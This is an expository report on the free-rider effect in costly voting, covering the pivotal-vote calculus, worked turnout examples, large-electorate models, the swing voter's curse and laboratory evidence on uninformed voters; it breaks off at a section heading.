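# The free-rider effect in costly voting: when a candidate's supporter can stay home because others will supply the winning votes

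## What does it mean to free-ride on other people's votes?

Voting takes time and effort, but everyone who prefers the winning side benefits from the win, including those who stayed home. The free-rider effect in costly voting is the lower turnout that results when a candidate's supporters expect others to supply the votes needed. For example, one member of a ten-person club wants it to adopt proposal A, but voting means giving up an evening to attend a meeting. Five other members come to every meeting and always back A. Even if she stays home, A wins by five votes to at most four, so she skips the meeting and still gets the result she wants.

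She may care about A a great deal and still stay home, because she is confident that the other five will vote. If one of them fell ill, the meeting could split four against four, and she would have a reason to go.

### The calculus of voting

Nearly everything that follows uses the same simple setting. Two candidates (or two proposals), A and B, stand for election. The one with more votes wins, and a fair coin toss settles a tie. A voter receives a benefit *v* if her candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If she votes, she bears a cost *c*, whoever wins. People decide whether to vote without seeing what the others do. The coin toss is a convention, and some real elections settle ties differently. In Oregon referenda the status quo survives a tie, and in France the older candidate takes the seat.

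In this setting, a supporter's vote can matter in only two situations. If the other votes are tied, her vote breaks the tie and raises her candidate's chance of winning from one half to certainty. If her candidate is one vote behind, her vote makes a tie and raises the chance from zero to one half. In both situations her vote is pivotal and worth half of *v* to her, and in all others it is worth nothing. If voting costs more than half of *v*, she should stay home even when she knows that her vote will be pivotal, so the interesting cases are those with a lower cost.

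Before the election she does not know which situation she is in, so she has to weigh the chances, using a comparison called the calculus of voting. She multiplies the increase in her candidate's chance of winning if she votes by the benefit of a win, then adds any satisfaction she gets from doing her civic duty. If the total exceeds the cost of voting, she votes. Suppose a win is worth 100 dollars to her, voting takes an evening she values at 10 dollars, and she feels no duty. A pivotal vote would raise her candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If she sees a one-in-four chance that her vote will be pivotal, voting brings an expected 12.50 dollars and she goes. If she puts the chance at one in ten, it brings 5 dollars and she stays home.

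The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s and remains the usual starting point. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, trace it to Anthony Downs, to Gordon Tullock, and to William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, whose 1968 version included the term for duty. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) opens with a version in which costs differ from person to person and the benefit is scaled so that the gain from voting is the chance of being pivotal minus the cost. People whose cost falls below some threshold vote, and the rest do not. Even in this basic version, the less popular candidate may be almost certain to win if she has more supporters with low voting costs than her opponent does.

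The calculus has trouble explaining turnout in large electorates. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, observed that the cost of voting is low enough for millions of people to vote, so the chance of any one vote deciding an election is usually negligible. He allowed that the chance could be significant in a race that a citizen expected to be very close. But when the chance is negligible, multiplying it by any ordinary benefit gives a product smaller than even a small cost. The paradox of not voting is that a great many people vote in national elections even though, by this reasoning, almost nobody should.

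One reply is that citizens who value voting for its own sake, out of a sense of duty, can rationally vote however small their chance of deciding the election. Palfrey and Rosenthal objected that a fixed sense of duty cannot explain why turnout varies so much. More Americans vote in presidential years than in off years, and contested elections draw more voters than uncontested ones. In the old one-party South, where the primary effectively decided the winner, people were often more likely to vote in the primary than in the general election. These patterns suggest that voters respond to whether their votes might matter, though they don't prove that voters calculate probabilities.

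Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, replied by counting the benefits to other people. If a voter cares about others' well-being, she can multiply her tiny chance of deciding the election by the gain to an entire population, and the result may make voting worth the trip. This explains a good deal of voting in large elections, but it doesn't explain why the club member would vote. Her chance of being pivotal is exactly zero, so her vote has no expected benefit however many people stand to gain. She would come to the meeting only out of a sense of duty or because she enjoyed the evening itself.

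Palfrey and Rosenthal answered that the paradox rests on a mistake. A voter's chance of being pivotal can be very small if everyone else votes, but it is one if nobody else does. So we can't assume that everybody will vote, infer that each person's vote is worthless, and conclude that nobody will vote, because the conclusion contradicts the assumption. Turnout and the chance of being pivotal have to be calculated together, and when Palfrey and Rosenthal did this, they found that substantial turnout was possible. Their reply is useful for understanding free riding because its premise is that the value of a vote depends on what the voter expects other people to do, including those on her own side.

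### Kinds of voter

The people in the club example differ in three ways that are easy to confuse: what they want, what they know, and how they decide whether to turn up.

A partisan prefers one candidate whatever further facts emerge. The club member is a partisan for A, since nothing she might learn about the proposals would change her mind. A partisan may still choose not to vote, as she does in the example. An uninformed voter lacks the facts that would show which candidate serves her better. The five who have not read the proposals are uninformed. They back A, but B might suit some of them better.

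A committed voter turns out regardless of the cost or the chance of changing the result, while a discretionary voter turns out only when the expected benefit covers the cost. The club member is discretionary and the five are committed. Lack of information does not make anyone committed. Many people who know little about an election do not vote in it, so a supporter of A who counted on their votes would be making a mistake.

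The distinction between committed and discretionary voters is clearest at shareholder meetings, because the law requires some shareholders to vote. *Free-riders and Underdogs* (Cvijanović, Groen-Xu and Zachariadis, 2019) studied votes at American companies, where mutual funds must vote and report how they voted. These funds make up about 20 percent of shareholders on average. The study treats them as "regular", or committed, voters and suggests that a family with a very large block of shares is one too, because voting is always worthwhile for it. Hedge funds and private wealth managers can choose whether to vote. Excluding mandatory votes, participation averaged 73 percent and varied considerably between proposals.

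The original papers use the word "partisan" in two incompatible senses. For Cvijanović and colleagues, voters are partisan if they have a preferred alternative, and many of these partisans abstain. In *No Midcost Democracy* (2025), partisan voters are the citizens who always turn out, as opposed to those who vote only when they think their votes might make a difference. The club member is partisan only in the first sense. In this report, "partisan" always has the first sense, and people who always vote are called "committed voters".

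Palfrey and Rosenthal call a side "committed" when its members have made definite choices while the other side's members leave theirs to chance. Members of a committed side who vote do so because they benefit from it, given what everyone else is doing. They might stay home if the cost of voting were higher, unlike the five in the club.

### Other reasons to stay home

Not everyone who skips an election is free-riding. At least three other explanations produce the same empty chair.

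The simplest reason to abstain is indifference. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs (1957) has each citizen estimate how much better off she would be under one party than under the other, and abstain if the difference is zero. Downs adds that people notice only differences large enough to impress them, so a citizen may be indifferent even though one party would serve her better, and better information could bring her out to vote. A free rider differs from an indifferent abstainer because she gets something she wanted from the result.

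Abstaining because one vote has almost no chance of mattering is harder to tell apart from free riding, since the free rider also stays home because her vote is unlikely to matter. The two differ in why the vote is unlikely to matter. In an electorate of millions, the chance that one vote decides the result is tiny for nearly everybody on both sides, even when the polls show a dead heat. Someone who stays home in a dead heat cannot be relying on others to deliver the win, since her candidate may well lose. In the ten-member club, her vote has no chance of mattering because A already has enough votes without her, and that would change if A lost one of its reliable supporters.

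A voter who stays home because she has no chance of changing the result is not necessarily free riding. Each of the four opponents in the club can work out that A has five sure votes, so no single vote for B can change the result. An opponent who stays home for that reason has given up. She and the club member both save an evening, and both stay home because their votes are unlikely to be pivotal. But only the club member is free riding, because other people's votes give her the result she wanted.

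In a real election, a voter can have both motives at once. A supporter of a popular candidate in a large city may think that her side already has the votes, and also that one vote in half a million never decides anything. If she stays home, an observer can't tell which thought kept her there. Comparing turnout on the two sides is more informative, because electorate size alone should discourage both about equally, whereas reliance on other people's votes should discourage mainly the supporters of the expected winner.

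The remaining explanation is deference to people who know more. A member who cannot tell which proposal is better may prefer to leave the decision to those who have studied the proposals and share her aims. She would do so even if voting cost nothing, because her vote might overturn a better-informed choice (the swing voter's curse). Cvijanović and colleagues rightly assign this motive to a separate branch of the literature. The club example is nearly the opposite, because the member who stays home knows exactly what she wants and relies on people who have not read what they are voting on.

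### How the phrase came into use

The idea of free riding is older than its application to turnout. In his 1957 article, Downs asked why citizens know so little about politics. He argued that if most voters were well informed, governments would have to adopt policies that served the majority, and every member of that majority would benefit whether or not he had helped bring the policies about. Each citizen therefore has a motive to avoid his share of the effort. Governments usually solve this problem for benefits such as national defence through compulsory taxation, but Downs saw no workable way to force people to be well informed. He was describing free riding, though not by that name, and he applied it to the effort of learning about politics rather than the effort of voting.

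Palfrey and Rosenthal applied the argument to the act of voting. They described elections as a contest between two teams in which each player has two motives: to vote in order to win, and to abstain in order to "free-ride on the voting of other members" of her own team. Two very small elections separate these motives. With one supporter on each side, neither has a teammate to free-ride on, so only the competitive motive remains. With two supporters of A and no opponents, one vote is enough for A to win, and each supporter would rather the other cast it. Most elections involve both motives. Palfrey and Rosenthal concluded that majorities "have greater incentives to free-ride" and so turn out less heavily than minorities.

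Later authors used the phrase for that difference in turnout. In Cvijanović and colleagues' study of shareholders, the free-rider effect is the lower participation of people with popular preferences, and the underdog effect is the higher participation of people with unpopular ones. In their account, discretionary shareholders on the majority side can rely on one another's votes, but they rely especially on the votes of regular voters who agree with them.

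*Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), which reports an experiment on group cooperation, uses the term "democratic free-riding" more loosely, to mean that people who abstain do better than people who vote. When voting was free, abstainers earned 3.48 units less from their group's institution than active voters in the same group and round. At a voting cost of 1 there was no clear difference, and at a cost of 3 abstainers earned 1.84 units more. When voting had a cost, rounds in which abstainers did relatively well tended to lead to more abstention in the next round. This comparison covers all voters and abstainers, whichever option they favour, so it is not evidence that supporters of a popular option in particular stay home.

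Relying on uninformed voters is a special case of the narrower idea, in which the votes are safer. A supporter who counts on fellow discretionary partisans relies on people who are equally tempted to stay home. If all six of A's supporters in the club were like her, each might leave the voting to the other five, and A could lose to a handful of opponents. The five who always come remove that danger because they do not weigh the lost evening against the chance that their votes will matter. Their commitment protects her more than their ignorance does. A mutual fund that must vote and has studied the proposal closely would serve a like-minded shareholder just as well. The five voters' ignorance matters because they have never compared A with B, so she can safely stay home only while they keep backing A without making that comparison.

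## When is it rational for a supporter to stay home?

The club member could skip her meeting because she knew how five other people would vote. Few supporters know that much. One may be only fairly sure of her allies, and another may know how many allies she has but not how many opponents will come. The easiest way to find a rule that covers all these cases is to hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and ask what one more vote for A would add.

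### The pivotal-vote rule

Let M be A's votes minus B's votes among everyone except her. Her vote is pivotal, and so worth *v*/2 to her, only if M is 0 (a tie) or −1 (A is one behind). She pays *c* whatever M turns out to be. She should therefore vote only if

(*v*/2) × [P(M = 0) + P(M = −1)] ≥ *c*,

where P stands for the probability she assigns to each event. The sum in brackets is her chance of casting a pivotal vote, and the rule amounts to requiring that this chance be at least 2*c*/*v*.

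A supporter of A can fail this test under a strong condition or a weak one. The strong condition, which the club member meets, is that M is certain to be at least 1. The bracket is then zero, so she abstains at any positive cost.

Under the weak condition, her vote could be pivotal, but the chance is too small to justify the cost of voting, *c*. By staying home, she saves *c* for certain but risks A losing because she didn't vote. This counts as free riding only if the chance of being pivotal is small because A is probably ahead, not because A is almost certain to lose.

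### A worked example

Suppose a win is worth 10 to a supporter of candidate A and voting costs her 1, so voting is worthwhile only if she has at least a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. Four opponents each vote independently with probability one half. *k* of A's other supporters are certain to vote, and she is the only one still deciding.

The four opponents can come or stay home in 16 equally likely combinations. In one of these nobody comes, in four exactly one person comes, in six two come, in four three come, and in one all four come. If *k* is 3, her vote matters when three opponents come (without her, A ties) or when all four do (without her, A is one vote behind). That happens in 5 of the 16 combinations, so voting brings her an expected benefit of 5 × 5/16, or about 1.56.

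| Certain votes for A (*k*) | A's chance of winning without her | Chance that her vote is pivotal | Expected gain from voting | Best choice at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 5/16 | 1.56 | Vote |
| 1 | 18.8% | 10/16 | 3.13 | Vote |
| 2 | 50.0% | 10/16 | 3.13 | Vote |
| 3 | 81.3% | 5/16 | 1.56 | Vote |
| 4 | 96.9% | 1/16 | 0.31 | Stay home |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Stay home |

She votes if A has three or fewer certain votes and stays home if A has four or more, even though A needs five to be sure of winning. With four, A loses only if all four opponents vote and the tie-breaking coin toss goes against A, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Removing that risk by voting is worth only 0.31 to her, and voting costs her 1. The last row is the original club, with its five reliable voters and four opponents.

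The upper rows are less intuitive. With no allies, she has nobody to free-ride on, but she gains only half as much from voting as she would with one ally, because A will probably lose whatever she does. One ally's certain vote would bring A nearly level with the opposition, which casts two votes on average. Certain votes remove her incentive only after they have put A ahead.

Under the rule, going from *k* to *k* + 1 certain votes changes her gain from voting by *v*/2 times the difference between the probability that the opponents cast *k* + 2 votes and the probability that they cast exactly *k*. Another ally therefore makes her more willing to vote as long as *k* + 2 is the more likely count, and less willing once *k* is more likely. Reliable allies don't always discourage turnout, because an ally who brings a trailing candidate closer to a tie encourages it.

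### What the answer depends on

The strong condition requires A to have more certain votes than the opponents could cast. In the example, that means five votes, although the opponents cast only two on average. A ten-member club can meet this requirement. In a large electorate where 40 percent of people prefer B, more than 40 percent would have to be committed to voting for A before a supporter could be sure A would win. Most people who rely on others' votes must therefore be relying on the weak condition, which is a bet on how many opponents will vote, and they can change their minds.

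The cost of voting matters only relative to the benefit of winning. With four certain votes, the supporter in the example stays home when a win is worth 10 to her, but she would be willing to vote if it were worth 32 or more. With five certain votes, no benefit is large enough to make voting worthwhile. A larger benefit can therefore lead a supporter to vote if she is abstaining under the weak condition, but not if she is abstaining under the strong one.

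People abstain more often when voting costs more. In the group experiment reported in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, each participant received 10 units per round and could vote for one of three ways to divide a common pot. Participants abstained on 2.4 percent of occasions when voting was free, 26.7 percent when it cost 1 unit and 40.0 percent when it cost 3. Because they were not choosing between two candidates, these figures support the rule's prediction that higher costs increase abstention, but not its exact form.

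In a small meeting, the tie rule can also determine whether she should vote. Suppose A is the status quo and survives a tie, as in an Oregon referendum. Her vote then matters only if A is one behind, but in that case it is worth the full *v*. Four certain votes now guarantee the win. With three, her gain from voting falls from 1.56 to 0.63 under this rule, so she stays home at three instead of four. If ties go to B, her vote matters only when the other votes are tied. She still abstains when A has four certain votes, but now also when A has none, because making a tie no longer helps.

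So far, we have assumed that A's five reliable voters are certain to turn up and vote for A. Suppose instead that each turns up with probability 0.9, independently of the others, so that all five turn up only 59 percent of the time. Or suppose that all five turn up, but each votes for A with probability 0.9 and otherwise votes for B. The gain from voting changes as follows.

| Reliable voters | All certain to back A | Each turns up with probability 0.9 | Each turns up, and backs A with probability 0.9 |
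|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

At a cost of 1, doubt about whether the others will attend changes none of her decisions. But the strong condition no longer holds, because with five reliable voters she would now come if voting cost less than 0.24. Doubt about which way the others will vote gives her more reason to come than doubt about their attendance, because a defector takes a vote from A and gives one to B, moving M by two. With four reliable voters, this doubt is enough to bring her to the meeting.

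These figures assume that each voter's reliability is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all of A's reliable voters travel on one bus, which breaks down one time in ten. With five of them, the gain from voting is 0.16, compared with 0.24 in the table. With ten, it is still 0.16, because extra allies don't protect her against a mishap that stops them all. If the ten travelled separately, the gain would fall to 0.00006.

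Her vote can be worthless even when A might lose, if the other supporters' votes all depend on the same thing. For example, all five reliable voters might follow the same newspaper, which has a one-in-ten chance of switching its endorsement to B. A wins without her if the newspaper stays with A, and if it switches, B gets at least five votes and she can't catch up alone. Her vote is never pivotal, so she should stay home, even though A loses one time in ten. Doubt about other voters gives her a reason to vote only when it makes a near-tie more likely.

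### Large electorates

The bus and the newspaper are small examples of aggregate uncertainty, which is doubt about what share of the electorate supports each candidate rather than about how individuals will act. In a large electorate, this uncertainty matters more than anything else in the rule.

Suppose that 1,000 other people will all vote and that each is known to favour A with probability 60 percent. The chance of an exact tie is about one in 29 billion. Now suppose that nobody knows the true level of support, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent. The average is still 60 percent, but the chance of a tie is now about one in 300. With 10,000 voters, the chance is about one in 3,000 if support is uncertain, but one in a number about ninety digits long if support is known to be 60 percent.

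A tie requires an electorate that is split nearly evenly. If everybody knows that the split is 60 to 40, a tie would take an extraordinary run of chance events among individual voters, and the probability of such a run falls exponentially as the electorate grows. If the split is uncertain, it may turn out to be even. The possible vote totals are then spread over a range proportional to the number of voters *n*, so the probability of any particular total, including a tie, is roughly 1/*n*.

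Myatt (2012) explains in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* that when everybody votes, the chance of a tie is about *f*(½)/*n*, where *f*(½) measures how plausible voters find an even split. I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer derived this result in 1975. Myatt halves the figure because one vote can only create or break a tie.

Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, builds a full model of turnout on this foundation. All voters have the same *v* and *c*, all are discretionary, and nobody knows exactly how popular the candidates are. Turnout rises until the chance of changing the outcome has fallen to *c*/*v*, where voting just repays its cost. For a population in which 75 percent are eligible to vote and the leading candidate has about 60 percent support, this gives a rule of thumb:

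turnout rate ≈ (benefit of winning ÷ cost of voting) ÷ (population × width of the 95 percent confidence interval for the leader's support).

Suppose an opinion poll in a city of 100,000 people puts the leader's support between 57 and 62 percent. Each voter values a win at 2,500 times the cost of voting, so he will vote if he has a 1-in-2,500 chance of changing the outcome. Dividing 2,500 by 100,000 × 0.05, where 0.05 is the width of the poll's range, gives one half. Myatt predicts turnout of just over 50 percent of those eligible.

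The formula is simple because of the particular numbers used to derive it. Before rounding, expected turnout is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*f*(*p*) × *v*/(*cn*), where *p* is the leader's expected support, *n* is now the number of eligible voters and *f*(*p*) measures how tightly beliefs cluster around *p*. If those beliefs follow a bell curve, *f*(*p*) is about 1.56 divided by the width of the interval. With *p* at 0.6 and *n* at three quarters of the population, the constants multiply to almost exactly 1. Other populations would need a different constant, but turnout would depend on the other quantities in the same proportions.

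In Myatt's equilibrium, the trailing side turns out more heavily, by enough to make the race look even, so a voter can have a 1-in-2,500 chance of mattering even when a poll shows a lead of about 20 points. If both sides turned out at the same rate, a tie would require the leader's true support to be 50 percent, more than seven standard deviations from the centre of the poll's estimate, and her supporters could safely stay home. The prediction of 50 percent turnout therefore depends on the opponents' response as much as on the uncertainty, and it also assumes that everyone has the same voting cost. If costs vary, the trailing side closes only part of the gap, and turnout eventually falls towards zero as polls become very precise.

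In a larger population, supporters must be willing to vote at longer odds. For half of the eligible voters to turn out in a population of 5 million, with the same poll, each must be willing to vote for a 1-in-125,000 chance of changing the outcome. If voting costs $5, each must value the win at $625,000, which is hard to believe of a selfish voter. But suppose that a voter expects the right winner to improve every citizen's life by $250 a year for five years, and that he gives each other person's gain one ten-thousandth of the weight he gives his own. Myatt calculates that this mild concern for others is enough. This conclusion depends heavily on the $250 figure. A voter who saw a difference of only $25 a year between the candidates would need ten times as much concern for others.

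Myatt notes that the model can accommodate people who always vote. They change the level of support at which a tie would occur. Suppose that committed voters give A a lead of 10,000 votes and that 50,000 discretionary voters remain, of whom between 45 and 55 percent prefer A. If half of each group votes, B can beat A by at most 2,500 votes among them, and A still wins by 7,500, so no supporter of A has a realistic chance of being pivotal. The strong condition still fails, because at least 22,500 people prefer B, and they could overturn the lead if they all voted while A's discretionary supporters stayed home.

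### Voters who misjudge their chances

All of this assumes that voters know their chance of being pivotal, or at least act as if they did. Reshef Meir and Ganesh Ghalme drop that assumption. In their model a voter still compares the expected benefit with the cost, but her estimate of her own influence may be wrong. That estimate can only fall as the expected number of voters or the expected margin grows. In *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024), fully rational voters turn out in a very large electorate only if they have no net cost of voting, while voters who overestimate their influence can sustain substantial turnout.

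The later version, *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, locates the difference in what voters believe about a dead heat. If their estimate shrinks to nothing in a large electorate even when they expect a tie, turnout collapses. If it shrinks for any definite margin but stays above some fixed level when they expect a tie, there are stable outcomes in which many people vote and the race is close. (The first result seems to contradict Myatt's. It doesn't, because Meir and Ghalme's rational voters know the candidates' overall support and do not value a win more in a larger electorate.)

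A voter might overrate her influence because she judges the race from the few people she knows. If she has ten acquaintances and the electorate is evenly split, the probability of a tie among them is about 25 percent, whether the electorate has a thousand people or a hundred million. The probability is still 20 percent if the split is 60 to 40, but drops below 3 percent if it is 80 to 20. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* also considers voters who use a rule of thumb based on the margin, and voters who judge their influence correctly but care more about larger elections.

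The last of those percentages matters most for the free-rider effect. Overestimating the chance of being pivotal leads people to vote in races that look close. It has much less effect on the supporter of a candidate with a large and visible lead, because a wide margin also lowers her estimate. In the earlier table, she votes if she believes her chance of being pivotal is at least one in five. With four certain votes, the true chance is one in 16, and a moderately inflated estimate would lead her to vote. With five, the true chance is zero, and she would vote only if she doubted that those five votes were certain.

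At the far extreme, voters ignore the odds that their vote will matter. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model* (Wolf and Meir, 2026) studies two candidates competing for voters who each act as if they alone decided the election. Such a voter abstains when the difference between the candidates' platforms is too small to justify her cost of voting, but she never free-rides, because other people's votes do not enter her decision. She would vote in every row of the table.

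Field experiments give mixed evidence about how much real voters respond to the odds. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls indicating that a race was either close or less close. The recipients revised their beliefs, though they still overestimated the probability of a very close election, but their turnout did not respond. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between closeness and turnout, though the strength of that evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. By contrast, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reports that such messages did raise turnout. It also cautions that some earlier experiments compared messages about closeness with messages on other themes, so the wording might account for their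 results. If beliefs about closeness have no effect, the probability term in the rule explains little about turnout, and free riding in large elections should be weak.

### Duty, self-expression and the size of the win

Many people vote in races they know are already decided, so one could object that the rule leaves out why people vote. They may feel obliged to, enjoy declaring their support, or want their candidate to win by a lot. Each of these motives changes a different part of the rule, and some reduce free riding more than others.

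A sense of duty lowers a supporter's net cost of voting. If she gets satisfaction *d* from having done her part, her net cost is *c* − *d*, and she votes if the expected gain covers it. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* likewise includes duty in an "effective cost", and sets that cost at zero when duty outweighs the burden of voting. Suppose duty is worth 0.8 to the supporter in the table. Her net cost falls to 0.2, so she now votes when A has four certain votes, where the gain is 0.31, but still stays home when A has five. She votes in every row only if her sense of duty covers the whole cost, and she is then a committed voter on whom others can rely.

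This repair can look too easy, because a large enough *d* will explain any vote. In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), Ordeshook looked back on his 1968 article with Riker and wrote that they originally aimed to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is. Adding the duty term raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. That worry is fair if the observer can adjust *d* to fit each vote, but it has less force if *d* stays fixed while other things change. A supporter whose duty covers only part of the cost should still become less willing to vote as A's lead becomes safer, which is a prediction we can test.

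Self-expression also belongs on the cost side, but it rewards only a vote for A. A dutiful voter can satisfy her conscience by voting for anyone, or perhaps by handing in a blank ballot. Someone who wants to stand up for A gets nothing from a blank ballot or a vote for another candidate, and she may lose interest if A disappoints her, even though her duty to vote is unchanged. As long as her pleasure doesn't depend on how the others vote, it affects the calculation in the same way as *d*. Her chance of being pivotal in a decided race is still zero, but she has a reason to vote anyway.

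Wanting a large margin changes the benefit of voting. The basic rule assumes that a win by one vote is as good as a win by a thousand. Let W(M) be the value the supporter places on a final margin of M votes for A. Voting moves the margin from M to M + 1, so her expected gain is the average of W(M + 1) − W(M) over the margins she thinks possible. If she cares only about winning, W is 0 for a loss, *v*/2 for a tie and *v* for a win, and the formula reduces to the basic rule. If she also values each additional vote at *b*, perhaps because a bigger win would give A more authority in office, her gain is at least *b* whatever the others do. The strong condition then keeps her home only if the cost is more than *b*, rather than at every positive cost.

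That may not help A much. Adding one more vote to a landslide is rarely worth giving up an evening, and at *b* = 0.1 the supporter in the table still stays home when A has five certain votes. Supporters who want a large margin can also still free ride, because they enjoy a big win whether or not they contributed to it. If a supporter values the first hundred votes of a lead more than the next hundred, her own vote is worth less to her as others supply more, and she can rely on them for the large margin too.

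## Why would uninformed voters be certain to back one candidate?

The club member can skip her meeting because five colleagues who haven't read the proposals always come and vote for A. This is odd, because if they want the better proposal to win and know they haven't done the reading, they might prefer to leave the choice to members who have. She could then no longer count on their votes.

### The swing voter's curse

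Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) gave the classic argument for staying home in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In their example, voting is free, and voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive or cheap to carry out. All of them want the alternative only if it is cheap. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters think there is a 90 percent chance that the alternative is expensive.

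An uninformed voter who is 90 percent sure that the status quo is better can still be wrong to vote for it. Suppose that all the uninformed voters do so. If the alternative is expensive, the informed voters choose the status quo too, and it wins whatever she does. Her vote can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative, which happens only if the alternative is cheap. In that case she has voted for the wrong side. Her belief is correct across all elections, but it is a bad guide to the few in which her vote counts.

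It isn't stable for all the uninformed voters to back the alternative either, because their votes would matter only when the informed voters were backing the status quo, and each would want to switch back. Abstention is stable because if the other uninformed voters stay home, an uninformed voter can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by creating a tie against that voter's choice.

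The smallest version has one informed voter and two uninformed ones. The table shows how the chance that the better option wins depends on what the uninformed voters do.

| The other uninformed voter | She votes for the status quo | She abstains | She votes for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the status quo | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Abstains | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| Votes for the alternative | 100% | 55% | 10% |

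If both uninformed voters follow their belief, they outvote the informed person and the result is wrong one time in ten. The result is never wrong if both abstain, or if they vote for opposite sides and cancel out, but to cancel out they would need to agree beforehand who votes which way. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, note that the best result in an ordinary election may be hard to reach because it may require voters of the same type to act differently.

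A stronger belief doesn't necessarily produce more votes. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's results for large electorates, the 90 percent figure has no effect. It can still matter in a small group where perhaps nobody knows the answer. Suppose each of the other members has a one-in-four chance of being informed, and the uninformed ones abstain. If nobody else is informed, her vote raises the chance of a good choice from 50 to 90 percent. If exactly one other member is informed, her vote does harm when her belief is wrong and changes nothing when it is right. With a 90 percent belief, she should vote if there are fewer than 24 other members and abstain if there are more. With a belief of 5/9, she should abstain even if there is only one other member.

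So a supporter of the status quo might get some uninformed votes in a small committee with few experts. In a large electorate, the supporter cannot count on votes from uninformed people who share the informed voters' aims and think carefully about their votes.

### Votes that cancel a surplus of partisans

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model adds partisans on both sides, who always vote because voting is free. The remaining voters are independents, who prefer whichever candidate the facts favour. Some independents know the facts and vote accordingly. If A has more partisans than B, A starts ahead regardless of merit, and the informed independents may be too few to make up the difference. The uninformed independents now have a reason to vote for B, because their votes can remove A's head start.

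Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the electorate who are partisans for A and B, *i* the share who are independents, and *q* the fraction of independents who know the facts. If *a* is larger than *b* and there are enough uninformed independents to close the gap, then in a large electorate the fraction of them who vote for B approaches

(*a* − *b*) / (*i*(1 − *q*)),

and the rest abstain. In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36 percent of voters are partisans for one candidate, 28 percent are partisans for the other, and 36 percent are independents, of whom one in ten is informed. About a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the candidate with fewer partisans. Their votes amount to 8 percent of the electorate, which is exactly the gap. The informed independents are only 3.6 percent of the electorate, but they decide the election, and their candidate wins by about 5 percent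 of the votes cast.

The uninformed independents vote against the side with more partisans, which is A's, even if they think A is probably the better candidate. So only B's supporters could rely on these votes. But the votes only bring B level with A, and by the pivotal-vote rule, bringing a trailing candidate level makes an additional vote more valuable. A supporter of B therefore has little reason to stay home.

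B's partisans might do better as a group if some of them stayed home. Suppose that B's partisans at the polls made up only 20 percent of the electorate instead of 28 percent, and that everyone expected this. A's surplus would double to 16 percent, and twice as many uninformed independents would vote for B to cancel it. B's chances would be about the same, and the partisans who stayed home would avoid the trouble of voting. This argument goes beyond what Feddersen and Pesendorfer claimed for their model, and it works only if uninformed independents will take the trouble that those partisans avoid. They note that adding a cost of voting to the model would bring back the paradox of not voting in large electorates.

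All the uninformed independents are certain to back the same candidate in one case, when A's surplus of partisans is too large for them to cancel. Suppose that 60 percent of voters are partisans for A, 20 percent are partisans for B, and 20 percent are independents, again with one in ten informed. Every uninformed independent is then certain to vote for B, but B still loses, with at most 40 percent of the vote.

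### What uninformed people do in the laboratory

This reasoning is difficult for people who, by assumption, know little about the election. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007), in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, tested whether people follow it. Groups of 17 or 21 students at New York University voted, at no cost, on which of two jars was the right one, and all of them gained if the group chose correctly. Each student had a one-in-four chance of learning the answer. The experimenters added 0, 6 or 12 partisan votes, always for jar 1. In some sessions the two jars were equally likely to be right, and in others jar 1 was right with probability 5/9.

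Students who knew the answer voted for it 99 percent of the time. The table shows what the uninformed students did in groups of 21, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

| Chance that jar 1 is right | Partisan votes for jar 1 | Voted for jar 1 | Voted for jar 2 | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 9% (0) | 9% (0) | 83% (100) |
| 1/2 | 6 | 20% (0) | 42% (33) | 38% (67) |
| 1/2 | 12 | 21% (0) | 48% (69) | 31% (31) |
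| 5/9 | 0 | 10% (0) | 2% (0) | 88% (100) |
| 5/9 | 6 | 11% (0) | 35% (32) | 54% (68) |
| 5/9 | 12 | 18% (0) | 62% (69) | 21% (31) |

The fourth row is the most direct test of the club member's assumption. The odds gave uninformed students a mild reason to prefer jar 1, and voting for it was free, yet only one in ten did. Nearly all the others abstained, which avoided the risk of cancelling the vote of someone who knew the answer. When the experimenters added partisans for jar 1, many uninformed students switched from abstaining to voting for jar 2. A partisan for jar 1 would therefore have been wrong to expect uninformed students to follow the odds.

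In theory, no uninformed student should have voted for jar 1, but in some conditions about a fifth did, and those votes added to the partisans' advantage. The corrected results in Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2008), *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, show the effect on accuracy. With 12 partisans and even odds, groups always chose correctly when jar 1 was right. When jar 2 was right, they scored only 50 percent, counting a tie as half, against a predicted 98 percent. That 50 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only five elections. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), which reports the original experiment with smaller groups, also found that voters compensated only partly for partisans.

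Unlike real voters, these students knew how likely the others were to be informed and that every informed student wanted the same outcome they did. A voter who suspects that informed voters have different aims has much less reason to defer to them.

### Do people defer to better-informed neighbours?
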